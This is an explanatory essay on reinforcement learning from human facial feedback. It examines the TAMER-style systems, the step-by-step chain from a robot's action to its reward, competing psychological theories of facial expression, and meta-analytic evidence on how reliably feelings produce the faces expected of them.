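# Can a robot read approval from a teacher's face?

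## How does a robot turn a face into a reward, and what does that assume?

Some robots learn from people's facial expressions. A camera films a person as she watches the robot work, and a program converts her expressions into a score for what the robot has just done. A smile usually raises the score and a frown lowers it. Over many repetitions, the robot comes to favour the actions that scored well. Engineers have built systems of this kind since at least 2007. Whether they can work outside a demonstration depends on how much a face reveals about what someone thinks or feels. Researchers in affective science, the study of emotion and feeling, disagree about this.

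The robot only needs the face to show the teacher's approval, meaning her judgement of whether the robot's last action was good or bad for the task. This is separate from her mood and from how much she likes the robot. A cheerful teacher who is fond of the robot can still think it put the cup in the wrong place.

### Learning from a person's feedback

The underlying technique is reinforcement learning. An agent (the program that chooses the robot's actions) observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its goal is to maximise the total r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps after the next one counts about a third as much.

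A programmer usually writes the rule that determines a robot's reward. Often that rule gives a reward only when the robot reaches its goal, so the robot must work out which of its many earlier actions deserved the credit. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, attribute much of the trial and error that robots need to this delay. A person who reacts to each action as it happens can shorten the process. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the reward rule in this arrangement as existing only in the teacher's mind. The teacher need not be able to do the task herself, as long as she can judge it well.

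The standard method for learning from such evaluative feedback is TAMER, devised by the computer scientists W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone. It is inspired by clicker training, in which an animal trainer marks good behaviour with a click. The TAMER teacher presses one button for good and another for bad. From these presses, the agent learns a model, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the feedback that action a would earn in state s. Suppose the model predicts 0.2 for turning left at a junction, the agent turns left, and the teacher presses "good", which counts as +1. The agent then adjusts the model to shrink the squared gap between 0.2 and 1, which raises its next prediction for that turn. To act, the agent picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. It does not add up future rewards as ordinary reinforcement learning does, on the assumption that a person who judges an action has already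 taken its consequences into account.

People get tired of pressing buttons to give feedback. Li and colleagues report that in several TAMER studies the teachers gave plenty of feedback early in training and very little afterwards. Facial expressions change without the teacher having to remember to give feedback. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* that people already scowl at robot vacuum cleaners without meaning to teach them anything. Such unintentional reactions are called implicit feedback, and a household robot that could use them might keep learning for years after its owner bought it. However, Cui and colleagues expect a minute of implicit feedback to contain less information than a minute of deliberate teaching, and to be harder to interpret.

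### The fixed table

The simplest way to turn a face into a reward is to recognise the emotion it shows and look up the number assigned to that emotion. Joost Broekens did this in 2007 with a simulated robot learning a standard task in a grid-like world. A program analysed a human observer's expressions in real time, adding to the robot's reward for positive expressions and subtracting from it for negative ones. The robot learned the task faster than an identical one without an observer. Expression recognition was crude enough at the time that the system relied on nine stickers on the observer's face, as Li and colleagues note.

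DQN-TAMER uses a later version of the same table. Arakawa and colleagues put a small wheeled robot in a physical maze and pointed a camera at a person. A neural network classified each face as neutral, anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise. Happiness became a reward of +1, while anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness became −1. (The paper gives no value for neutral or surprise, so presumably those faces produced no feedback.) The network misread the face and flipped the sign of the reward in around 15% of cases, but the robot still learned the maze well.

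This is encouraging, but less so than it sounds. The robot car was a demonstration, and the paper reports no comparison runs for it. The algorithm also learns from the task's own reward. It keeps separate estimates from that reward and from the person, and it reduces the weight on the person's estimate at every step, so mistakes in the human feedback matter less and less. According to Cui and colleagues, the experimenters had explicitly asked people to teach with their faces, and a smile made on request for a camera is close to a button press. Finally, the 15% counts only the software's misreadings of the face. It doesn't count any cases in which the software correctly read a smile on someone who thought the robot had gone the wrong way.

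Later designs replace the table with a conversion learned from data. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict a teacher's key presses from her face, and Cui and colleagues trained one to predict the task's reward from the reactions of people watching.

### From the robot's act to the reward

Five steps connect a robot's action to the numerical reward it receives. Suppose a robot is learning to load a dishwasher while its owner, who acts as the teacher, stands in the kitchen. The owner evaluates what the robot did, the evaluation produces a feeling, and the feeling moves the owner's face. Software then labels the movement and converts the label into a reward. Any of these steps can fail.

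Suppose a robot puts a plate in the rack and its owner smiles. Her smile is evidence about the plate only if she saw and judged it, and she may be smiling at a message on her phone. Even if she is reacting to the plate, Cui and colleagues observe that reactions follow an event after a variable delay, or come before it when people see it coming, so the robot may attribute her smile at the plate to the fork it placed next. Arakawa and colleagues tested the effect of delay with a simulated teacher in a simulated maze. When they added the teacher's feedback directly to the reward, the agent learned faster than it did without feedback if the feedback arrived immediately, but not if it could arrive one or two steps late.

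Even if the teacher saw the plate and judged it well placed, she may feel nothing about it, particularly if it is the fortieth plate. She may also feel good because of news she had that day, even though the plate is upside down. Psychologists use the word valence for how pleasant or unpleasant a state feels, and in both cases her valence differs from her judgement. Some robots nevertheless use valence itself as a reward. In *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills*, Gordon and colleagues built a robot companion for children playing a language game on a tablet. Software estimated each child's valence and engagement from the face, and a formula with preset weights combined the two into the robot's reward. This is sensible for a robot that is choosing how to motivate a child, but it would be a poor substitute for the child's opinion of whether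 the robot had done something correctly.

A person's face may also fail to show a feeling, or may suggest a different one. The owner may be pleased while her face stays still, or annoyed but smiling because a guest has walked in. Even when her face moves as expected, the software can miss it, for example by returning "neutral" when she smiles with her head turned towards the sink. Many spontaneous facial movements are small and last less than half a second, and Cui and colleagues warn that recognition systems trained on exaggerated or acted faces can have trouble detecting them.

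The table can give the wrong reward even when every earlier step has worked. For example, a glass slips, the robot catches it, and the owner gasps. The software correctly labels her face as fear, and the table returns −1, so the robot is punished for catching the glass.

These failures compound. If, for illustration, each of the five steps held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about 59% of the time. The reward will sometimes have the correct sign by luck even when a step fails, because there are only two signs. Still, we can infer very little about the reward's error rate from the error rate of the face-reading software.

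### Emotion is not yet approval

Affective science has mostly studied one part of this chain, from felt state to facial movement. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* (2021) describes the long-standing hypothesis that certain emotional states map reliably and specifically onto the facial movements that express them. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of the evidence on that hypothesis, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) concentrate on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, because researchers have studied those six far more than any others. Approval is not among them, so even with a perfect detector of happiness, the robot would learn only that its teacher is happy. Somebody would still have to show that she is happy because the robot acted well, and that she would not have been happy otherwise.

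Appraisal theories would shorten this extra step. An appraisal is a person's evaluation of what an event means for her, and on these theories particular appraisals directly produce particular elements of a facial expression. Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, contrast this view with the usual research, which assumes a handful of emotions with a typical face for each. If appraisal theories are right, a robot might read an evaluation from a facial movement without first naming an emotion. An appraisal is still broader than a judgment of the robot's last action, because the owner may be reacting to something else, such as the unpleasant noise of the dishwasher.

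### Describing a face without explaining it

To test this, researchers need to record what a face did without deciding in advance why. Most use the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It assigns each visible movement a numbered action unit, or AU. AU12 pulls the lip corners up and is the core of a smile. AU6 raises the cheeks, using the outer part of the muscle around the eye. AU4 lowers the brows. Human coders can score these from video, and software now estimates them too. For example, the network in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) estimated 31 action units and five other actions, such as a hand over the face, in 45,231 videos of people's reactions.

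The supposed expressions overlap in the action units they use. The classic happy face, often called a Duchenne smile, combines AU6 with AU12. But in the published descriptions that Barrett and colleagues collect, AU12 also appears in embarrassment and, on one side of the mouth, in contempt. The DQN-TAMER table assigns +1 to happiness and −1 to contempt, so the same movement of the lip corners can be part of a reward or a punishment, depending on the rest of the face. AU4 appears in descriptions of anger, sadness, fear, confusion and pain, so a teacher who lowers her brows may be confused about what the robot is trying to do rather than disapproving of it.

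### When may one reason back from a face?

An experiment on facial expression typically starts with a known state. For example, the experimenter makes people happy and counts how many smile. This is forward inference, and it gives p(face | state), the probability of the facial movement given the state. A robot has only the movement, so it needs reverse inference, which gives p(state | face), the probability of the state given the movement. The two probabilities can be very different. Nearly everyone who has just run for a bus is out of breath, but most people who are out of breath have not been running for a bus.

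A fixed table relies on a reverse inference every time it returns a number, as does any application that reports an emotion from a face. Barrett and colleagues quote the description of a commercial service, Microsoft's Emotion API, which listed the same eight categories as the DQN-TAMER classifier and presented their facial expressions as universal. They argue that a reverse inference is justified only if the facial movement meets four criteria, and that otherwise one should call a smile a smile and not an expression of happiness.

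Reliability is how often the state produces the movement. Following earlier researchers, Barrett and colleagues count a rate of 70 to 90% as strong evidence, 40 to 69% as moderate and 20 to 39% as weak. Results in the weak band may well beat chance, but a robot whose teacher smiles at three good actions in ten gets no smile for the other seven, so "better than chance" is a poor guide for an engineer.

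Specificity is how rarely the movement occurs when the state is absent. By the review's standard, a scowl counts as the expression of anger only if it does not also accompany sadness, confusion, indigestion or an attempt to influence somebody more often than chance would predict. Reliability and specificity have to be measured together, because a movement can score high on one and fail completely on the other. A teacher who smiles throughout a lesson smiles at every good action but also at every bad one, so her smile is useless as feedback.

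A finding generalises if the same pattern appears in other studies and other populations, including infants, people blind from birth and members of small, remote societies, and if laboratory results hold in ordinary life. For a robot, the difficult step is generalising from people who know they are teaching it to people who merely share a kitchen with it.

Validity is the hardest of the four. Even if a movement tracks a supposed state perfectly, someone must show by independent means that the person was in that state. Barrett and colleagues want measures that do not rest on anyone's subjective report, and they say that studies almost never address the question. The problem looks more manageable for approval, because approval is a judgement and an experimenter can ask the teacher for it or give her a button to press. Li and colleagues recorded faces and key presses together, so researchers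 can check one against the other. They can do this without settling what happiness is, though the presses are an imperfect standard because a tired teacher leaves some out.

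## What do rival theories of facial expression say a smile means?

When the owner of the dishwasher robot smiles at a well-placed plate, psychologists can explain her smile in at least four ways. Perhaps she enjoyed what she saw, and people have evolved to smile when they enjoy something. Perhaps she has learned to smile in situations like this one, and would show the same pleasure differently in other situations. She might be smiling to keep things friendly with whoever is watching. Or her cheek muscles may have responded directly to her judgement that the job was going well. These explanations give the robot very different grounds for counting the smile as approval. The theorists wrote about emotion and communication, not about people who teach robots, so their predictions for a teacher have to be inferred.

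### Basic emotion theory: the smile of enjoyment

In the best-known theory, set out in *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, Paul Ekman (1992) proposes that emotions such as anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment and disgust are separate states, which evolved because they helped our ancestors deal quickly with recurring problems like danger and loss. Each has its own facial signal and its own kind of trigger. These emotions can begin before a person notices them, and they don't require a decision. If approving of a robot's action brings enjoyment, the teacher should therefore smile without deciding to, which is what a robot relying on implicit feedback needs.

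Ekman holds that a single emotion can have many facial expressions. He and Friesen described more than 60 for anger. All of them have lowered brows, raised upper eyelids and tightened lips, while other movements vary with what provoked the anger and whether the person is controlling it. Ekman calls such a group of related states and expressions a family, and he says the boundaries between families are not fuzzy.

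The common core of enjoyment expressions is the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks. Ekman et al. (1988) hypothesised that people who honestly described pleasant feelings would show this smile more often than people who pretended to enjoy themselves while feeling bad. *Not all smiles are created equal* lists other proposed marks of real enjoyment, including a movement that is smooth and equally strong on both sides of the face. By this account, a robot that treats every raised lip corner as a reward is making an error that better software could correct.

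Better software would still leave a problem, because amusement, relief, pride, sensory pleasure and exhilaration all share this one smile, according to Ekman's (1993) *Facial Expression and Emotion*. The owner may be proud of the robot, relieved that it has finally finished, or amused by its clumsiness. The Paul Ekman Group's *Science of Smiling* reports that positive experiences differ only in the timing and intensity of the smile, so a single camera frame could not separate them.

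This tradition can link enjoyment to evaluation. Ekman cites the psychologists Nancy Stein and Tom Trabasso, who hold that people feel happy when they attain or keep a goal, and angry when somebody causes them to lose one. A Duchenne smile would then be evidence that one of the owner's goals had been met, such as leaving the house by eight, but it would not show which one.

A missing smile is even harder to interpret. Ekman accepts that an emotion can occur without any visible signal, either because it was too weak to cross a threshold that may differ between people or because the person was holding it back. He and Friesen also proposed that cultures have display rules about who can show which emotions, to whom and when. They introduced the idea to explain how people could share the same underlying expressions but look different in company. A teacher who has learned not to show irritation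 in front of guests would be following a display rule.

These qualifications are plausible, but together they make the theory hard to test, because a theorist can blame any missing smile on a display rule or a weak emotion. A fair test needs people who have no reason to hide their feelings and independent evidence that they are enjoying themselves.

### What the labelling studies established

The claim that certain facial expressions are universal rests largely on studies using photographs. Ekman, Sorenson and Friesen reported in 1969 that people in both literate and preliterate cultures chose the predicted emotions for pictures of faces, with higher agreement in the literate groups. *Facial Expressions* (Ekman, 1999) pools such studies from 21 literate countries, in which observers picked one word for each photograph from a list of six to ten emotions. In all 21 countries, most observers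 picked the intended word for happiness, sadness and disgust. Most also did so for surprise in 20 countries, fear in 19 and anger in 18. In the six remaining cases, the intended word was still the most common choice.

People in these countries might all have learned the expressions from films and television. To rule this out, Ekman went to Papua New Guinea in 1967 to study the South Fore, most of whom had seen few or no outsiders. A translator read each person a short story and asked which photograph fitted it. The South Fore made the same choices as people elsewhere, except that they did not distinguish fear from surprise. However, the story for fear names the emotion. In the version reproduced in the textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, a wild pig stands in a doorway and the person in the house is "very afraid of it", so listeners could have matched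 the face to the word without considering the situation.

The psychologist James Russell objected that observers agreed only because they had to choose from a list of words. Ekman replies that if the listed words had nothing to do with the faces, people would have scattered their choices among them. He also cites a study in which Russell and his co-workers let Canadians, Greeks and Japanese use any word they liked. For the six emotions, the most frequent word was the expected one in 17 of 18 cases. This is a good answer to Russell's objection, although later work in small-scale societies has reopened the wider question of whether the agreement is universal.

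The problem for the robot is that these studies measure how observers label posed faces, which researchers chose for how well they portrayed an emotion. They do not measure how often a happy person makes the happy face, or how often somebody making it is happy. Ekman himself wrote in 1993 that studies of faces out of context show what a face can signal, not what it typically signals.

Dacher Keltner, Alan Cowen and colleagues have since revised the theory. They propose around twenty expressions, many involving the voice or body as well as the face, and they allow emotions to blend gradually into one another. In a passage that Barrett and colleagues quote, Keltner and Daniel Cordaro deny that every experience of an emotion matches a single set of facial movements. The longer list includes confusion, which would help a robot avoid mistaking a puzzled teacher for an angry one. But there is little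 evidence for the additions. Barrett and colleagues cite a database search that returned over 700 entries on facial expression for the six usual emotions, and fewer than 70 for a list including love, shame, contempt and interest. The review's examples from the longer list don't include approval either.

### The constructionist view: no fixed face to find

Lisa Feldman Barrett, the review's first author, has a different theory of emotion, in which a word like "anger" names a category of varied episodes, much as "weather" covers both drizzle and heat. In her account, the brain uses past experience to construct each episode to suit the situation, and facial movements depend on that situation. A person may scowl, smile or gasp when angry, and may also scowl when only concentrating.

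Ekman would accept all of these examples, but the two sides disagree about their cause. Basic emotion theorists usually attribute the unexpected faces to something separate from the emotion, such as a display rule or an effort to suppress it. Constructionists expect the variation because they think how tired the owner is, what she remembers and who else is in the kitchen all help produce her expression. They don't think there is a standard expression underneath.

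Russell, who is also usually counted as a constructionist, thinks the face shows something simpler. Scherer, Mortillaro and Mehu (2013), in *Understanding the Mechanisms Underlying the Production of Facial Expression of Emotion*, write that in his view expressions indicate valence (how good or bad a person feels) and activation (how stirred up they feel). If he is right, a robot could learn from a smile that its teacher probably feels good, but not what she feels good about.

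The best argument for the constructionist view starts from weak results. If people scowl in three of every ten angry episodes, something must explain the other seven, and Barrett and colleagues point out that people may express anger in those episodes in other, perhaps quite regular, ways. They add that experimenters almost always compare how often the expected face appears with chance, and rarely test a rival hypothesis about context. Both theories are compatible with a result somewhat above chance, so such a result can't show which is right.

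Ekman's best counter-argument is that it is hard to think of a common experience that would teach everybody to smile in enjoyment. Someone who thinks that people learn their expressions can explain widespread agreement by experiences that all humans share. For example, every infant screws up its face to spit out bad food, and could later extend that face to anything distasteful. Ekman grants that this might explain disgust, and offers a similar explanation for the raised brows of surprise, which let in more light, but he finds the smile much harder to explain this way. A constructionist can accept that smiling is innate and still deny that the smile belongs to one emotion, but she must then explain why smiling and pleasure go together as often as they do.

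The constructionist view also risks fitting any result, because expressions that vary with context look the same as expressions that vary without a pattern until someone specifies the context in advance. To test the view, a researcher has to predict which situations will produce which facial expressions.

Constructionists would predict that a teacher has no single facial expression for approval. In the first week, she might smile when the robot puts a plate in the right place. By the third, she might turn back to her newspaper because she no longer feels the need to supervise. A robot could still learn that turning away is a good sign from this person in this kitchen, but it could not learn this from a table of expressions and their meanings that someone else had filled in beforehand.

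In the 2019 review, Barrett and her colleagues ask whether the evidence justifies the uses that companies, courts and schools make of what they call the common view, a simplified belief that each emotion has its own diagnostic face. They state that the review is not a referendum on basic emotion theory or on any psychologist's research programme, which would include Ekman's. Their criticism covers some of their own work, since two of them, Ralph Adolphs and Seth Pollak, had run experiments with the kind of posed photographs that the review calls flawed.

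### The behavioural ecology view: smiling at somebody

Alan Fridlund, and more recently Carlos Crivelli, explain facial expressions in terms of communication instead of feeling. According to Scherer and colleagues, Fridlund holds that expressions evolved as social messages that tell a particular audience what the sender intends. On this view, a smile means something like "let us stay friendly", and a scowl is closer to "back off".

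The argument for this is evolutionary. An animal whose face automatically revealed its inner state would give rivals information they could exploit. Natural selection should therefore favour animals that make a display when it helps them. Other animals will keep paying attention to the display as long as it helps them guess what the animal making it will do next. That animal may well feel something, but the display does not depend on the feeling.

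On this view, the first question is whom the owner is smiling at. If she thinks the robot is a machine that cannot see her, she has no reason to smile at it, even if it stacks the plates well. If a friend is beside her, the smile may be for the friend. If she knows that the robot learns from her face, she can use a smile as an instruction.

That last case changes how one should think about deliberate smiles, such as those in the DQN-TAMER demonstration. For Fridlund, people routinely use their faces to influence others, so a smile made for the robot's benefit is an ordinary smile. On his view, it conveys what the teacher wants from the robot, which can differ from what she thinks of its last action. After a failed attempt, she might smile to encourage the robot to try again, as she would with a child.

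Ekman calls the choice between social signal and emotional response a false dichotomy, because an expression can be both. People react emotionally to thunder and music when they are alone, and he thinks company can strengthen or weaken an expression without causing it. He also complains that Fridlund explains away solitary expressions by saying the person is imagining an audience. This complaint is fair unless Fridlund's side can predict when people will imagine one. Experiments that vary who is watching are a more direct test.

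The two sides are closer on what an observer can learn from a face. Ekman writes that a viewer of his photograph of an angry-looking woman in New Guinea might conclude that somebody has insulted her, that she feels tense, or that she is about to hit someone. He thinks observers could agree on each of these conclusions more often than chance, but admits that nobody knows which ones people typically draw in real life.

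### Appraisal theories: from a judgement to a muscle

Appraisal theories come closest to what the robot needs, and the most detailed of them is Klaus Scherer's component process model. According to Scherer and colleagues, a person responds to an event by checking whether it is relevant, what it implies for her goals, whether she can cope with it and whether it fits her standards. She makes these checks in that order, often unconsciously. Each result triggers its own muscle movements, which build up over time into the expression we see.

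If the robot drops a mug, the sudden crash raises the owner's brows and upper eyelids. The unpleasant noise may also wrinkle her nose or pull down the corners of her mouth. She did not expect it, so her brows come down. Then she realises the mug is broken and presses her lips together. On this model, the final face is the sum of several judgements, though an observer might call it anger. Full textbook expressions should be rare, because so many combinations are possible.

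Scherer and colleagues list which movements each judgement should produce. The table below sets some of their predictions beside the experimental findings they review.

| Judgement of the event | Predicted movement | Findings by 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Brows rise (AU1, AU2) and upper eyelids rise (AU5) | More activity in the forehead for new smells |
| Pleasant in itself | Lip corners rise (AU12), lips part (AU25) | More activity in the smiling muscle |
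| Unpleasant in itself | Nose wrinkles (AU9), upper lip rises (AU10) or lip corners drop (AU15) | More activity in the frowning muscle |
| Not what she expected | Brows lower (AU4) and eyelids tighten (AU7) | Not among the three checks with supporting evidence |
| Helps her goal | Cheeks and lip corners rise (AU6, AU12), lips part | More activity in the smiling muscle |
| Blocks her goal | Chin rises (AU17) with lips tight or pressed (AU23, AU24) | More activity in the frowning muscle |
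| Breaks an outside standard | Upper lip rises (AU10) | Untested |

These experiments are more direct than the photograph studies because the researchers changed people's judgement of a situation and then measured their facial muscles. They mostly used electromyography, in which electrodes on the skin pick up muscle activity. When Tatjana Aue and her co-workers let people win or lose money, the smiling muscle was more active after wins. Craig Smith had people imagine scenarios and found that the frowning muscle responded more to obstacles than to the effort they expected to make. Whether someone else was responsible for the situation made no difference to the frown. If that holds in a kitchen, the owner's frown would look the same whether the robot had blocked the rack or she had.

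In the table, raised lip corners appear under both "pleasant" and "helps her goal", so even by Scherer's own predictions, a robot can't tell from a smile whether a teacher likes its cheerful chime or is satisfied with its work. The model links a lowered brow to an unfamiliar or unexpected event, while the experiments link it to unpleasantness and blocked goals. A teacher may therefore lower her brows when the robot makes a mistake or when it does something right in a way she has never seen before.

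In a later experiment, *Appraisals Generate Specific Configurations of Facial Muscle Movements in a Gambling Task*, Gentsch, Grandjean and Scherer (2015) showed people whether they had won, lost or broken even, and varied how much power they had over the outcome. Wins and losses began to affect the face about 600 milliseconds after people saw the result, and power began to affect it after about 800. People's faces responded much the same to wins and losses when they had low power, but differed more when they had high power. By analogy, a teacher who can stop or correct the robot might show more of her opinion on her face than one who can only watch, though the study did not involve judging a robot.

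Gentsch and colleagues review earlier work and find that the frowning muscle responds to unpleasant events after about 400 to 700 milliseconds, and to blocked goals after about 800 to 1,000. In principle, a robot might use the delay to tell irritation at a noise from disappointment at a result. In practice this would be very hard, because the robot has only a camera and one plate to judge from. Researchers use electromyography, which registers muscle activity too slight to see, and average it over many trials. In one unpublished experiment on power, Gentsch and colleagues suspect that 12 trials per condition were too few to detect an effect.

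The evidence for smiles is less consistent than the evidence for frowns. Most of the studies found more cheek activity after good outcomes, but a few found more after bad ones. Gentsch and colleagues suggest that the cheek may respond more to very good and very bad outcomes than to those in between. If so, a program that treats more cheek activity as more approval will sometimes reward the robot for a very bad outcome.

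Observers do seem able to use these cues. In *Investigating Appraisal-Driven Facial Expression and Inference in Emotion Communication*, Scherer, Mortillaro and colleagues showed observers videos of people watching television commercials chosen because they were likely to provoke particular appraisals. The observers systematically inferred specific appraisals from the viewers' faces. The viewers were much like a teacher watching a robot, since they were reacting to something they saw and were not posing. But commercials, unlike a correctly loaded fork, are made to provoke a reaction.

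Andrew Ortony and Terence Turner made a bolder version of the claim in 1990, proposing that single muscle actions carry universal meaning and that whole expressions do not. Ekman answers that there was no evidence of such meaning for the four actions they described. He argues that even if single actions did have a meaning, they might have acquired it from whole expressions. A lowered brow, for example, could suggest an obstacle because people know it from angry faces. The muscle experiments weaken this reply somewhat, because they measure what people's faces do and not how observers interpret them. The experiments cannot show whether single actions or whole expressions came first in evolution, but a robot's ability to read a face doesn't depend on the answer.

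An owner who approves of the robot's action presumably judges that it helped with the job and that it was done properly. Under the model, the first judgement should raise her cheeks and lip corners, and there is experimental support for this. The second falls under the model's check against standards, which Scherer and colleagues describe as untested. The two judgements can also conflict. If the robot forces a plate into a gap that is too small, the owner gets her plate in the rack but sees it done badly. Under the model, her face would show some mixture of a smile and a raised upper lip, and the robot would have to learn from both.

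### Where the theories meet

Despite their disputes, these theorists can all accept that faces carry some information above chance and that context matters. Scherer and colleagues call most of their predictions probabilistic, and they combine "push" effects, which come from bodily changes inside the person, with "pull" effects, which come from what the person wants to communicate. They think few expressions result from push effects alone, which concedes a good deal to Fridlund.

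For an engineer, the theories differ in what the robot should find out besides whether the teacher smiled. Under Ekman's theory, it should examine the muscles around her eyes and consider any reason she has to hide her feelings. A constructionist would have it learn her habits in that kitchen, and Fridlund would have it check whom she is looking at. Scherer would have it work out what she is trying to achieve and watch the order in which the parts of her face move.

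| Theory | Face that approval should produce | What a smile allows the robot to infer | What would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic emotion theory | A Duchenne smile, if approval brings enough enjoyment and the teacher has no reason to hide it | With raised cheeks, that she is enjoying something; without them, very little | People who are clearly enjoying themselves, with nothing to hide, rarely make this smile, or make it just as often without enjoyment |
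| Constructionist view | No single face; it depends on the person and the situation | Little from the smile alone, or on Russell's version that she probably feels good | One smile tracks the same state closely across many people and situations |
| Behavioural ecology view | Whatever display suits her purpose, and perhaps none if she thinks the robot cannot see | That she wants friendly dealings with somebody, who may not be the robot | People smile just as much with no audience, real or imagined, and their smiles do not help to predict what they do next |
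| Appraisal theories | Raised cheeks and lip corners when the action helps her goal | That she judged something pleasant or helpful | Changing only the judgement leaves the face unchanged, or opposite judgements regularly produce the same movement |

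## How often do feelings produce the faces expected of them?

Much of the dispute between the rival theories depends on how often people who have a feeling make the face that supposedly goes with it. To count this, researchers have to give people the feeling, check that they have it, and record their faces. Psychologists call this a production study. Such studies are much rarer than studies in which observers label photographs, partly because they take so long. In *More than just smiling*, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) estimate that coding a five-second clip by hand takes 30 to 45 minutes.

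### Inside an experiment

Namba, Kabir and colleagues (2017) analysed a typical experiment in *Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context*. Thirty-one students at Hiroshima University each sat alone at a computer and watched four film clips chosen to provoke amusement, disgust, sadness and surprise. After each clip, the student rated 16 feelings from 0 (not felt at all) to 8 (the strongest feeling of her life).

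A camera in the screen secretly filmed the students so that they would not adjust their faces for an audience. Afterwards the researchers told them about the filming and offered to delete the recordings. One student refused permission and the camera failed for another, which left 29 students and 116 recordings.

The first ten students saw a scene from *When Harry Met Sally* that was meant to be funny, but they rated themselves more embarrassed and confused than amused, so the researchers switched to a different clip. Without the ratings, the researchers would have counted every student in that group who didn't smile as a case of amusement without a smile.

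Two people who did not know the hypothesis then watched each recording without sound and picked the frame with the clearest reaction. A certified coder listed the action units in that frame, and a second coder agreed in 85.5% of cases. The students raised their lip corners (AU12) in 21% of the frames. Three of the four films were not meant to be funny, so this figure does not measure how often amused people smile.

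Finally, the researchers compared the students' facial movements with their ratings. A student's amusement rating was about two points higher when her lip corners were raised, with her other facial movements held constant. A raised upper lip was associated with a disgust rating about four points higher. However, when the researchers tried to predict the movements from the feelings, no rating significantly predicted raised lip corners. Tightened eyelids were more likely in students who reported happiness, but also in those who reported contempt. With so few recordings and so many feelings and movements to compare, the exact figures could easily change in another sample.

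*Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann, 2013) reviews laboratory experiments that reported at least one of three statistics. The first is the percentage of people who made the expected movement. The other two are correlations between the strength of the feeling and the strength of the expression, one calculated across different people and the other across different moments in one person's experience. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly.

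Reisenzein and colleagues consider the correlation between feeling and expression within one person the most informative. Suppose one dishwasher owner smiles at everything and another hardly moves her face. If both enjoy the robot's work equally, comparing them would suggest that smiling has little to do with enjoyment. Yet each may smile more on days when she enjoys the work more, and a robot with one teacher could learn from that.

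### Weak averages, or strong ones?

In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) ran three meta-analyses, averaging results across many experiments on the six most-studied emotions. In the first, they included only studies that used the Facial Action Coding System to look for the complete expression, and the average co-occurrence of emotion and face was .13. When they also accepted partial expressions and other ways of measuring the face, the average rose to .23. In the third, the average correlation between how intensely people said they felt an emotion and how intensely their faces showed it was .30.

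If the first two figures are read as proportions, about one person in eight showed the whole expected face, and fewer than one in four showed even part of it. By Barrett and colleagues' cut-offs, .23 is weak evidence of reliability, and .13 falls below the weak band, which starts at .20. Durán and Fernández-Dols conclude that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions. The match was best for disgust and worst for surprise. It also varied between samples, so the face of a teacher in her own kitchen might match her feelings considerably better or worse than average.

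In *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) drew the opposite conclusion from the same results. They point out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of personality and social psychology. They presumably mean the correlation of .30, which would put the average effect at about .20.

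They also object that Durán and Fernández-Dols left out studies that tracked the same person across several moments, and left studies of amusement out of their main analyses of happiness. Witkower and colleagues believe the associations would have been larger still with these studies included.

The objection about tracking the same person is a good one here, since a household robot watches the same few people every day. The objection about amusement helps the robot less, because an owner who approves of a well-placed plate is not usually amused by it. Ekman counts amusement as a form of enjoyment, so a test of his theory should probably include it, but an average that includes amusement would make the owner's face look easier to read than it is.

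The two sides disagree less about the numbers than about what to compare them with. Most behaviour has many causes, so psychologists are used to effects that explain only a little of it, and an effect can be large by their standards and still be of little use for judging one person at one moment. Suppose 23 of every 100 pleased people smile, compared with 10 of every 100 people who are not pleased. A study of several thousand people would establish this difference beyond reasonable doubt, but more data would not make it any bigger, and 77 of every 100 pleased people would still not be smiling.

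Barrett and colleagues had already found in 2019 that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not reliably or specifically enough for anyone to diagnose an emotion from the face. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, cite both sides of the later exchange and call the relationship between feelings and faces "weak and variable". Hardly anyone in this debate claims that there is no relationship.

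### Amusement is the exception

An average over six emotions hides large differences between them. The table below gives the main results from a review by Reisenzein and colleagues. The review is older than the meta-analysis, but it separates amusement from other pleasant feelings and includes correlations within a person.

| Feeling | Expected movements | People who showed them | Correlation within a person |
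|---|---|---|---|
| Amusement | Lip corners up | 57% at a joke, 90% at an unexpected funny event | .56 to .73 |
| Other pleasant feelings | Lip corners up | No figures | .04 to .36 for pictures, .19 for imagined scenes |
| Surprise | Brows up, eyes wide, mouth open | All three in 0 to 8% | .46 in one study |
| Disgust | Nose wrinkled, upper lip up | At least one in 11 to 37% in most studies | .04 to .35 |
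| Sadness | Inner brows up and drawn together, lip corners down | No figures | .24 for imagined scenes, .74 for a film |
| Anger | Brows down, eyelids and lips tight | 4% of children whose opponent cheated | .19 for imagined scenes |
| Fear | Brows up and drawn together, eyes wide, mouth stretched | At least one in 6 to 33% | .06 to .11 for imagined scenes |

Amusement is the only feeling that reliably produces the expected face. People smiled more at jokes and cartoons they found funnier, and every participant gave a Duchenne smile, with raised cheeks, when an experimenter clowned around. Ordinary jokes made 57% of people smile, but only 23% of people gave a Duchenne smile, so a robot that counted only smiles with raised cheeks would have missed more than half of the people who smiled.

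The sadness film also produced a high correlation, but it showed a woman crying, and viewers may have copied her face. The observers who rated the viewers' expressions could also have used other clues, such as a lowered head.

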